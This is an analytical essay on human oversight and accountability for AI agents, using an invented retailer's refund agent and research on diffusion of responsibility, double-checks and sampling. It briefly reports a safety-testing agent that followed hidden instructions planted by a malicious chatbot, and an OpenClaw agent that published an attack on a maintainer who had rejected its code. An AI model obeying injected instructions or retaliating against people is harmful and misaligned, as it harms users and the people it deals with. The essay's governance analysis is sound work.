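After a bad change, a software team usually adds another automated check. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that this widens the gap between approval and understanding once reviewers are overloaded. The engineer can see in a second that a check has passed, while reading the code takes minutes. With 200 changes to review, each added check that passes gives her another reason to skip the reading. Over time she also becomes less familiar with the code, so a proper review takes her longer. If it takes 20 minutes instead of 15, H, the number of changes she can properly review in the same hours, falls from 24 to 18.

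This is the most interesting claim in the paper and the least supported. A good check could also raise H. If an automated test reliably catches wrong prices and broken links, the engineer can stop looking for them and might need ten minutes instead of 15. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools can move the threshold, but they don't measure whether that gain outweighs the loss from skipped reading. To find out, a company could take a few changes and plant flaws that no automated check covers, show half of its engineers five green lights and the other half 50, and compare how many flaws each half catches.

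The checks also prove less than people tend to assume. They can show that a program builds and passes its existing tests, but not that those tests are sufficient or that the change does what anyone wanted. The retailer's AI committee likewise assumed that its departments' signatures proved more than they did.

### What the model assumes

Romanchuk and Bondar report no measurements. They state that their argument depends only on the existence of τ, not its value, and that their illustrations need no empirical confirmation. In a narrow sense they are right, because if a person can check 24 changes a day, some larger number must be too many for her. But a company needs to know whether it has reached that number, and it can't find that out from the model. The sharp threshold is also a guess. An engineer with seven minutes for each change would probably catch some of what she would catch in 15,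 and her reviews might get steadily worse without ever collapsing.

IMDA, the Singapore agency, suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to respond. These measurements would give a company a rough idea of whether reviewers are checking the agent's work. An engineer who approves 200 changes in a row after ten seconds each is probably not reading them. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since it could also mean that the agent's proposals are good.

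The conclusion also depends on every decision needing its own approval and on nobody being responsible for the batch, and a company can change both conditions. Romanchuk and Bondar present their remedies as trade-offs. A company can limit its agents to what people can check, which in the engineer's case means 24 changes a day and gives up most of the benefit. It can make somebody answerable for the results of a batch or of the whole system. Or it can let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability, which they say leaves the vacuum in place and only makes it official.

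The fourth position is to make someone answerable for the whole system. If D is a single refund, the vacuum remains under the model's own definition, because a person responsible for 3,000 refunds a day lacks the capacity to understand each one. The remedy works only if D is the decision to let the agent keep running under its present limits. One person can understand that decision if she has good evidence about how the agent behaves.

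### Answering for refunds that nobody has read

A factory manager can take responsibility for a million light bulbs after testing a few hundred chosen at random. The retailer could check refunds the same way. Each of its clerks settled about 40 requests a day. If checking a refund takes as long as settling one, checking all 3,000 a day would take 75 people, who could have settled the requests themselves. One person could check a random sample of 40 a day.

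Suppose the agent gets 1% of requests wrong. A random sample of 40 has about a one in three chance of including a mistake, and ten daily samples together have a 98% chance. If the checker finds no mistakes in ten days, the owner can tell the board with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than 0.75% of requests wrong. The board may decide that this is still too many, since it allows about 22 mistakes a day, but it has a figure to question, which the seven signatures did not provide.

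The figure is reliable only if the checker picks requests at random, recognises mistakes, and restarts the count if the supplier changes the model partway through.

Dayos, the automation firm whose agent resets passwords, does something similar. The agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer checks a sample of these records at each biweekly audit. Dayos limits this arrangement to reversible actions, which is sensible because sampling often misses rare mistakes.

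Suppose the refund agent leaks a customer's address once in every 10,000 requests. A checker who reads 40 requests a day would need 250 days on average to find a leak, and by then the agent would have leaked about 75 addresses. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner but would not undo any leaks. Romanchuk and Bondar's model is about this kind of irreversible decision, so sampling only partly addresses their concern. The retailer has to prevent leaks by limiting what the agent can read and whom it can write to.

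The retailer can also send unusual cases to a person before the agent acts. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions. It lists payments as irreversible, so on a strict reading a person would have to approve every refund. The retailer would probably have to require approval only above a set amount. If 20 refunds a day exceed 300 euros, a clerk can read all of them in half a day.

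### Whether AI reviewers can fill the gap

Another AI system can read 200 changes a day when people can't. IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents among its monitoring options, and one of its cases shows how a company can build review into the agent itself. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong. A second model checks whether each answer addresses the question, matches the evidence and contains no made-up information. If the agent can't pass both this check and a set of automatic scores within three attempts, the system ends the run. A job that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes, but the case doesn't include error rates.

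That reviewer has a narrow question and the evidence to answer it. A reviewer of the refund agent could be asked similar questions, such as whether the warehouse had received the goods before the agent paid. A safety judgement is broader, because the reviewer has to notice problems nobody asked about, such as the combination of access to private data and the ability to send email.

The closest test of that ability had discouraging results. For *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and compared their choices on 92 pairs with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human. In November, Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun of the test with newer models, two of which scored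 near chance and one below it.

With only 92 pairs, luck can easily raise or lower a score by ten points, so these results don't show that the newer models are worse. They suggest that a more capable model isn't automatically a better judge of this kind of question. Judging research proposals is also fairly different from judging a refund agent's permissions, and the human figure shows that people often disagree about such proposals too. Researchers have since built more tests in this area, such as *rTaste* (2026), which covers judgement in the early stages of research.

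An AI reviewer may also follow the hidden instructions it is supposed to catch. Google and three Singapore agencies tried out an agent that tests chatbots for safety. They had a malicious chatbot put harmful instructions in its replies, and in some runs the agent followed them and opened whatever web address the chatbot gave it. A model that reviews the refund agent's emails would read the same messages from strangers that the refund agent reads, and could follow the same hidden instruction.

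Even a perfect AI reviewer would not settle who is accountable. Romanchuk and Bondar's formula doesn't require E to be human, so a company could satisfy it on paper by giving an excellent model the formal right to approve changes. But as one AI professional told Nguyen and colleagues, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail." The retailer can use an AI reviewer to read all 3,000 requests, but a person still has to answer for relying on it. That person should be able to tell the board how many planted mistakes the reviewer catches.

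### When more effort doesn't help

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. This fits situations like that of the engineer who signs 200 changes a day, who may be conscientious. Several of their 20 conditions concern a system that is already running. It may run too fast for people to keep up, oversight may decay as models and staff change, and the person formally responsible may lack the authority to intervene.

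An agent from the open-source project OpenClaw published an attack on the software maintainer who had rejected its code, faster than anyone could have stepped in. OpenClaw had hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and no central way to switch agents off, and its licence disclaimed liability. The agent's operator remained unidentified for more than a week. Being more diligent would not have helped the maintainer, because he had nobody to question.

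Nguyen and colleagues don't think every case is this bad, and they rank the conditions by how hard they are to fix. The easiest is diffuse responsibility within a single organisation, which they think a company can fix by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking who does what. Most of the retailer's problems are at this end of the scale. Problems such as commercial pressure are harder because they would take new rules or incentives that some companies will resist. Attempts to hold the AI itself accountable are at the far end, because no arrangement can make them work.

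Their evidence shows that researchers and practitioners describe these conditions, but not how common the conditions are. They concede that OpenClaw may have met 17 of the 20 conditions because it is the most autonomous agent with public documentation. Effort can also be hard to distinguish from a changed arrangement. If the retailer names an owner and gives her a way to stop the agent, it has arguably made an effort and changed the arrangement.

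The distinction is still useful. Telling the engineer to read faster asks her for more effort, whereas cutting her load to 24 changes, or asking her to answer for the shop's error rate rather than each change, alters the arrangement.

### Keeping track of agents and stopping them

A person can take responsibility for a running agent only if the company knows the agent exists, can tell its actions from everyone else's and can switch it off. Singapore's framework covers most of these requirements. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the narrower problem of agent identity.

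Assigning responsibility starts with a register of the company's agents. IMDA recommends using one central system to issue agents' identities and track them along with their permissions, so that the company can spot agents behaving oddly and remove those it no longer needs. Without a register, an agent may keep running after its owner has left.

Each agent also needs its own identity. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, two of the agency's specialists warn that people often share their own passwords with agents. If the refund agent used the refunds manager's login, the log would show her name next to 3,000 requests a day, and nobody could tell which refunds she had approved herself. IT operations also couldn't cut the agent off without locking her out. NIST wants companies to give agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

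IMDA lets a company tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only the human user is satisfactory for accountability, because a department can spread responsibility among its members and someone must still answer for a supervising agent.

An agent's permissions should be narrow and should expire. NIST points out that people leave long-lived access keys in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. IMDA recommends permissions that cover only the task, end after a set time or session, and can't pass to another agent. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, applies this to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that states which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware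 blocks and logs anything outside those terms. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology and reports no failure rates, but the design requires the director to look at the limits every month.

She may have stopped reading them by the twelfth month. NIST warns of *consent fatigue*, in which an agent asks for approval so often that people click "allow" just to keep it working. Criminals already exploit this habit by sending someone repeated login requests until they accept one. This is evidence from outside AI for something like Romanchuk and Bondar's ritual review, and a reason to save human approval for a few important decisions.

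Logs let the owner find out what happened, but most record too little. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, the independent researcher Solozobov (2026) observes that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether it was good. For a refund, the log would need the customer's message, the state of the order, the rule the agent applied and the model version, as well as the amount. Solozobov scored four kinds of system on six types of record. Systems that follow written rules produce five of the six automatically, while agents produce none in full. These scores are based on analyzing designs, not measuring real companies.

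Approval to deploy should also expire. IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which events trigger a new review, such as a model update, a changed tool, odd behaviour or a new legal requirement. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. But rewording an instruction can be a major change. If somebody changes "refund when the goods arrive" to "refund when the customer has sent the goods", fraudsters could exploit the new rule before the committee notices the problem. The retailer could run its standard tests after every change and use the minor and major categories only to decide who reviews the results.

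Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the agent. IMDA asks for mechanisms to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and for systems that refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached. An agent with its own identity is easier to stop because IT can revoke its credentials and leave everything else running.

American companies don't yet have a finished standard for agents' identities. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments, but the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. (The page uses "SI",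 for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The retailer doesn't have to wait for a finished standard, since NIST says existing ones already support short-lived, narrow credentials.

### An approval record for the refund agent

With these means, the retailer can replace its seven signatures with one record. It first has to decide how many requests a day to start with. The risk officer had asked for a daily cap of 20,000 euros, which would leave less than seven euros for each of 3,000 requests. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, so the retailer starts with 300. The details below, like the rest of the example, are invented.

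| Entry | What the record states |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, supplier's release of 3 November, with its own login that no employee or other program uses |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name. If she changes jobs, the agent stops until a successor has reviewed the evidence and signed |
| Independent reviewer | The risk officer, by name, with a veto. The chief executive can overrule her in writing and then becomes the owner |
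| Permissions | Read the order that the request concerns. Refund up to 500 euros to the original means of payment. Write only to the email address on the order |
| Daily limits | 300 requests and 20,000 euros in total. The payment system enforces both |
| Test results | 14 wrong outcomes in 2,000 past requests. Obeyed hidden instructions in 3 of 200 test emails, and the permissions blocked the resulting action each time |
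| Worst plausible outcome | Pays 20,000 euros to fraudsters in one day |
| Safety judgement | Acceptable until the expiry date, because the daily cap limits the loss and the agent can't open or send other customers' data |
| Checks while running | A clerk checks 40 random requests a day and every refund over 300 euros. The log keeps the message, order, rule and model version |
| Who can stop it | The owner, the risk officer or the IT engineer on duty, at any hour, by revoking the login. Clerks take over urgent refunds |
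| Expiry | 10 February. The login stops working that day unless the owner and risk officer renew it |
| New approval before then | New model, tool or permission, higher limits, or six or more mistakes in a week's 280 random checks |

The record adds the safety judgement that the old file lacked, and the head of customer service has to state it. The entries above it give her evidence for the judgement and give the board something to question. Because she still sponsors the project, the record also includes the risk officer's veto. The record also depends on her having the time and budget that any real owner needs.

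In the weekend of fraudulent refunds, the payment system would now refuse further payments once they reached 20,000 euros on Saturday, and the engineer on duty would get an alert. If he revoked the login, the retailer would lose 20,000 euros at most. If he slept through the alert, it could lose another 20,000 on Sunday. On Monday the board would know who to ask about the cap and who to ask about the alert.

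A supplier's update would also no longer go unchecked. The contract would have to require the supplier to announce new models in advance, or to keep the old version available until the retailer has tested the new one. A small retailer may not be able to get such a clause, but it could still run its 200 test emails every night and stop the agent if the results change.

Checking the daily sample takes one clerk a full day. At 300 requests the agent replaces seven or eight clerks, so the checks use up a noticeable part of the savings. At 3,000 requests it would replace 75, and checking a sample of the same size would use up very little of the savings. The larger refunds would need more clerks as volume grew, but far fewer than the agent replaced.

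The work of renewing approvals grows with the number of agents. If the retailer eventually has 60 agents and renews each of them four times a year, the risk officer faces 240 renewals a year, or about one every working day. If a proper review takes three days, the retailer would need more than three full-time risk officers. Approvals of whole systems have their own G and H, and a company that renews everything on the same schedule can end up with ritual review at that level too. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels by how much they can do. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, and those at the highest need technical controls that enforce the rules while the agents run. The retailer could set expiry dates in a similar way, with yearly renewals for an agent that resets passwords and renewals every three months for one that pays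 out money.

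## Do more approvers mean less care?

The new record for the refund agent has two signatures, while the old file had seven. Supporters of a named owner expect this to help because they think each extra approver makes the others less careful, while supporters of shared approval see each one as another chance to catch a flaw. Both effects can occur at once, but people would have to become a lot less careful to cancel out the benefit of a second check. If one person working alone misses 20% of serious flaws, two people whose mistakes are unrelated will together miss fewer unless each misses more than about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. Whether more approvers help therefore depends on how much less careful each becomes and whether they start to make the same mistakes.

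### What bystanders do

The best-known evidence comes from emergencies. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk about college life over headphones, and one of the speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of students who believed that nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening.

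These figures are for individual students, but a victim needs only one helper. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of acting, and they act independently, somebody helps in 84% of cases, almost the same as with a single listener.

Peter Fischer and colleagues combined several decades of such experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis with more than 7,700 participants. On average, people helped less when others were present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 real public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

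The danger in the refund agent's 500-euro limit is harder to see than a street fight, because the limit looks ordinary until somebody multiplies it by 3,000 requests a day. An approver has to look for the danger before she can decide whether to act on it, and she can easily leave that to somebody else.

### When one yes is enough

Approvers can also approve something they would refuse if they were deciding alone. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, who could earn ten euros by agreeing to the death of a mouse. In one condition, 124 people each decided about a single mouse after reading how the gas would kill it and watching a video of the process.

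The other 128 people decided in groups of eight about eight mice, at the same moment and without knowing what the others chose. Anyone who agreed to the killing got ten euros whatever the rest of the group did. But if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. (These were surplus laboratory mice, which the laboratory would otherwise have gassed. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. A group's mice were saved only if all eight members refused the money, and every group lost all its mice. That rule explains the total loss more than the change in behaviour does. If people in groups had taken the money at the same rate as people deciding alone, about 99% of the groups would still have lost their mice.

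To explain the change in behaviour, Falk and colleagues looked instead at people's beliefs about being *pivotal*. A person is pivotal if her choice alone changes the outcome, which here required all seven others to refuse the money. Let p be the probability she gives to being pivotal, and m be how bad the deaths would be for her, as a multiple of what ten euros is worth to her. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die, and she ends up with 1 − m. If she refuses, they still die with probability 1 − p, and she ends up with −(1 − p)m on average. Taking the money is better for her whenever m is less than 1/p. Someone who thinks she has a 10% chance of being pivotal will refuse only if the deaths weigh more than ten times as much as the money.

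Consistent with this reasoning, people took the money more often when they thought they were less likely to be pivotal (a correlation of −0.54). Among those who were sure their choice made no difference, 17.9% still refused, presumably because they thought it wrong to take part at all. Falk and colleagues asked about beliefs only after people had chosen, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to excuse themselves. They later checked this by asking 87 uninvolved people to predict what groups would do in a second version of the experiment. These predictions were close to the participants' own estimates, so excuses probably explain little of the pattern.

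That second version replaced the mouse with a donation of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept ten euros for themselves instead. Of 120 people in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed a joint donation of 120 euros, 58.3% kept the money. Everyone in the groups, and most of those deciding alone, then faced an unexpected second round. The selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups after members learned that the donation was gone, but hardly changed among people deciding alone. This is a bad sign for companies, because approvers sign dozens of files and so have many chances to learn how little one signature matters.

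In another 30 groups, members chose one after another and knew what earlier members had done. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Only two groups made their donation. Even among people who went first, the share who chose selfishly rose from 43.3% in the first round to 76.7% in the second.

Falk and colleagues see the same reasoning in companies. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else to do it, but that this did not excuse him.

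### Whether a veto restores care

Most approval chains work by the opposite rule. The refund agent runs only if all seven departments sign. An approver who sees the other six signatures on the file knows that her decision determines whether the agent runs, so she can't use the excuse that the harm will happen anyway.

The donation experiment offers a little evidence about people in this position. While the donation was still intact, the next person to choose took the money in about 32% of cases, slightly less often than people deciding alone. The comparison is loose because more money was at stake for the charity in the groups, but it gives no reason to think that people with a real chance to prevent harm care less because others share the decision.

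However, a veto on paper may not be a real one. EY's September survey found that companies sometimes bypass governance to meet a deadline. If the head of security expects the sponsor to launch the agent without her, she is in much the same position as a member of the mouse groups. The same is true of each of three managers if the sponsor can go to whichever one is most likely to sign.

Majority voting also makes each member's vote less likely to decide the outcome. Suppose the retailer's AI committee has seven members and each has an 80% chance of voting yes. One member's vote changes the result only if the other six split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time.

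### The volunteer's dilemma

Even a real veto helps only if somebody finds the flaw. An approver may be willing to block a dangerous agent but not read the file because she expects another approver to. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985. *Let George Do It* illustrates it with a hazard that goes unreported because everybody believes someone else will call.

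Suppose that n approvers each decide, without seeing what the others do, whether to read the refund agent's file carefully. One careful reading is enough to find any serious flaw. Reading takes an approver c days, and if nobody reads, each approver can expect to lose the equivalent of b days' work. For example, a careful reading might take one day, so c is 1. If there is a one in ten chance that the file contains a serious flaw, and each approver would lose the equivalent of 50 days' work if nobody found it, then b is 5 and c/b is 0.2.

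Let q be the probability that an approver skips the reading, and assume it is the same for everyone. If she reads, she loses c. If she skips, she loses b only when all the others skip too, which has probability q^(n−1). If reading were the cheaper choice, everyone would read, and then each of them could save a day by leaving it to the others. If skipping were cheaper, nobody would read, and then it would pay somebody to start. So the only stable pattern in which everyone behaves alike is one where the two choices cost the same:

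c = b × q^(n−1)

This gives the probability that any one approver skips:

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that all n of them skip is q multiplied by itself n times:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The formula holds for two or more approvers. A single approver always reads, because reading takes one day and the loss is five days. The table uses c/b = 0.2. Its last column assumes that the approvers divide the loss equally instead of each bearing all of it, so two approvers would each stand to lose two and a half days.

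| Approvers | Chance that each one reads | Chance that nobody reads | Chance that nobody reads if they divide the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 46% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 100% |
| 8 | 21% | 16% | 100% |

The average number of careful readings stays at about 1.6 whether the company has two approvers or eight. Dividing the loss among the approvers is much worse, because with five of them each stands to lose only one day, which is as long as the reading takes, and with more than five, reading isn't worth it for anyone. A board that spreads the blame thinly after every failure could therefore do more damage than a long list of approvers would.

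Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. Approvers differ in how much time they have and how much they would suffer from a failure. A second careful reading may find flaws that the first missed. Most importantly, approvers can't all do each other's work. The finance department can't test for prompt injection, so security can't leave that to finance, and the task effectively has only one approver. The model fits flaws that any approver could notice but none is specifically responsible for finding, such as the daily total that the 500-euro limit allows.

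The model also has other stable patterns, in which one approver always reads and the rest never do. These work equally well with two approvers or eight, as long as the approvers know who the reader is. Naming an owner tells them. So the model is a better argument for telling approvers whose job it is to read than for shortening the list.

Experiments support only one of the theory's two predictions. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. The theory also predicts that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer, but according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), this typically doesn't happen in experiments. The same paper extends the model to cases where effort makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. In those cases, a larger group can do better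 or worse, depending on how much extra effort achieves.

This is close to the pattern among bystanders, where each person does less but the group doesn't necessarily do less in total. Volunteers in these experiments also know exactly what they are supposed to do, so groups probably perform better there than they would when approving an AI agent's deployment.

### Three ways that extra guards can backfire

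After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

One reason is *common-mode error*, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards. For example, every extra guard is another person who might secretly help the attackers, and one traitor can disable the whole force. Another is *social shirking*, Sagan's term for guards who relax because others are on duty. A third is *overcompensation*, in which people who feel well protected take more risks. At the retailer, the approvers would be exposed to common-mode error if they all relied on the supplier's test report. The sponsor would be overcompensating if she asked for wider permissions because seven departments would check them.

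Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that planners shouldn't assume guards have no effect on one another. But he objected that there was no public data on the strength of Sagan's effects, and showed that the results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards together stop 84% of attacks, and six stop none.

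Bunn then assumed instead that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85% of what it was. Under this assumption, the force's effectiveness rises until there are about five guards and declines only slowly after that. Seven guards would stop about 90% of attacks. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, seven would stop more than 99%. Bunn thinks a proportional reduction is more plausible, since many sites employ large forces and their managers evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the other five useless.

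He also gave reasons why adding guards might make each one perform better. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks. Both points apply to approvals. A security specialist who would give in to an impatient chief executive might hold firm if the legal department had found the same problem.

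Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three mechanisms into a simulation of a simple security system and added guards to it. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but made the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so Bunn's complaint about missing data still applies. The results do suggest that a company with seven approvers should worry at least as much about them all reading the same flawed report as about them reading it lazily.

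### Feeling less in control

Psychologists have also studied how people experience shared decisions. The feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, called the *sense of agency*, is closely linked to feeling responsible.

In *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), people watched a balloon inflate on a screen and tried to stop it before it burst. They lost points for stopping it, but far more if it burst. In half of the trials, they believed that another player could stop the balloon instead. The analysis of 20 people covered only trials in which they stopped it themselves, so their actual control was the same with and without the other player. They still rated their control about half a point lower, on a scale from one to eight, when the other player could have acted.

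However, participants lost fewer balloons with a partner, an average of 6.0 compared with 10.2 when they played alone, in the same number of trials. The partner was actually a computer program that sometimes stopped the balloon for them, and a real colleague might have been less dependable. Even so, the result suggests that feeling less in control doesn't necessarily lead to a worse outcome.

In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022), 40 people chose between gambles alone, with one partner, or in a group of five that decided by majority.

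Participants felt less responsible for a gamble's outcome with a partner than alone, and less still in a group of five. This was partly accurate, because each member of a group that size has less influence. The researchers also expected people to use the group to escape blame for bad outcomes, but they avoided blame less with others than alone. They also claimed more credit for good outcomes when they were with others. Every gamble had a 50% chance of success, which participants didn't know, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who feel less responsible also choose less carefully.

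Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Social Agency as a continuum* and concluded that close cooperation can strengthen people's sense of agency, while acting alongside others with little or no cooperation weakens it. Seven departments that sign a form one after another hardly cooperate. They might feel more in control if they met and tried to break the refund agent together. But the review isn't about approvals, and a stronger feeling of control could also make people overconfident.

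### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found little good evidence that this reduces errors. It describes an earlier review that identified only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check.

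The second check may achieve so little because it often isn't independent of the first. In one study that Zhao and colleagues cite, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, so a hospital that counts signatures would record very high compliance. But only about 1% of the checks were independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse had already told the second what to expect, which researchers call *primed* checking. The second nurse then confirms an answer instead of working it out.

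*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how this happens on children's wards. The hospital required two nurses to sign, but the wards were short of staff and time, so nurses used primed checks to meet the requirement. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole check for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse was probably right about most doses, just as the retailer's risk officer would be right about most renewals of an agent that hadn't changed.

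Staff also skip steps when they aren't busy with real patients. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital workers had to prepare an opioid safely and spot planted errors, they completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step.

Other studies are more favourable to double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that it reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30%. A missed dose is easy to notice, which may be why a second person helps. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, had a more puzzling result. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checks didn't differ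 significantly from those that checked everything. The units reported their own errors, and a unit that looks harder for errors may report more of them, so the survey can't show whether double-checking prevents errors.

### Two officials and one bribe

Companies and governments often require two people to approve a payment or a permit, partly to prevent corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this rule in a game with 192 people in Munich. A client could offer an official a bribe. The official could reject it, or take it and then decide whether to do the client a favour that cost outsiders more than the two of them gained. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the cost came out of a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

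In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they learned of each other's choice and decided again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice prevailed, so each official could veto a corrupt deal. Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. If two officials had each gone along with deals at that rate independently, only about 6% would have succeeded, but pairs completed 47%, and 42% when they had to split the bribe.

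Schikora's explanation is that two people talking it over were better than one at seeing what would profit them, and that thinking about profit crowded out their concern for the outsiders. The players kept the same partners for ten rounds, so an official who returned the favour could expect more bribes.

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and also found more corruption among groups than individuals, both in paying bribes and in receiving them. But *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found that applying a two-person rule to the people offering bribes had no effect when they played once and reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

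The retailer's approvers can share an interest in saying yes even if nobody bribes them. Suppose the head of customer service and the finance manager both receive a bonus if the refund agent saves money. Each has a veto, but each also has a reason to talk the other out of using it. The risk officer is a better second signatory than another manager with the same bonus, because the risk officer gains nothing from approval.

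### Assigning a code review to a person

The most relevant workplace experiment comes from Meta. Engineers there need at least one colleague to accept a change to the company's code, and they often send the request to a whole team. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that each team member was waiting for another to review the change.

In spring 2023, researchers divided 12,500 Meta engineers into two equal groups. In one group, whenever an engineer asked only a team for a review, the software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Reviews in that group took 11.6% less time from start to finish. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time looking at each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. Reviews that already had a named reviewer didn't slow down significantly, though one engineer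 had worried that they would. Meta then applied the rule to all reviews requested only from a team.

This randomised trial, with real work and thousands of people, is good evidence that naming someone gets a review done sooner. It doesn't show that the reviews got better, because Rigby and colleagues didn't count the defects that reviewers caught or missed. Saving an hour also matters more for a routine code change than for the decision to give an agent access to customers' money. The design is somewhat reassuring for supporters of shared approval, because Meta kept the team on the request when it added a name, so the named person could still draw on everyone else.

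### Approval rules to avoid

None of these studies compared the harm from agents approved by one person with the harm from agents approved by seven, so they don't show how many approvers a company should require, but they do give reasons to avoid certain rules regardless of how many approvers there are.

More approvers most clearly mean less care when any one of them can approve an agent alone, or when a sponsor can get around a refusal. Falk and colleagues found this drop in restraint twice, with different stakes, and it grew with practice. A company can avoid it by sending each agent to a fixed set of approvers and making their refusals binding. The refund agent's new record, for example, makes the risk officer's refusal binding.

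A company should also avoid asking several people to check the whole file without saying who has to do it. The volunteer's dilemma explains why each of them would read less, and the Meta trial shows that naming the person responsible at least speeds up the work. The retailer's specialists can keep their own checks, as long as somebody is also responsible for checking what the agent's permissions and limits allow in combination. Otherwise, flaws that fall between departments stay in the model's worst case. Giving somebody this responsibility doesn't ensure that the specialists will tell that person what they know.

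Hospital experience suggests that a second checker shouldn't start from the first checker's answer. The refund agent's new record has this weakness because the head of customer service and the risk officer both sign based on the same test results. If the project team chose the 200 test emails, a gap in that set would mislead both of them, and the second signature would add little. The risk officer should write some of the emails herself, run them before she sees the project team's results, and write down her conclusion before she reads the owner's.

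## Do groups judge safety better than their members?

A panel of specialists can reach a verdict that every member disagrees with, or fail to discuss something important that one member knows. Supporters of shared approval nonetheless expect a panel to know more than any single owner.

### How three doubts add up to an approval

Suppose the retailer leaves the decision to three approvers, who agree that the refund agent should run only if it is secure, lawful and reliable. Each has studied the whole file, but each doubts a different condition.

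| | Secure? | Lawful? | Reliable? | Should it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security lead | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Operations manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

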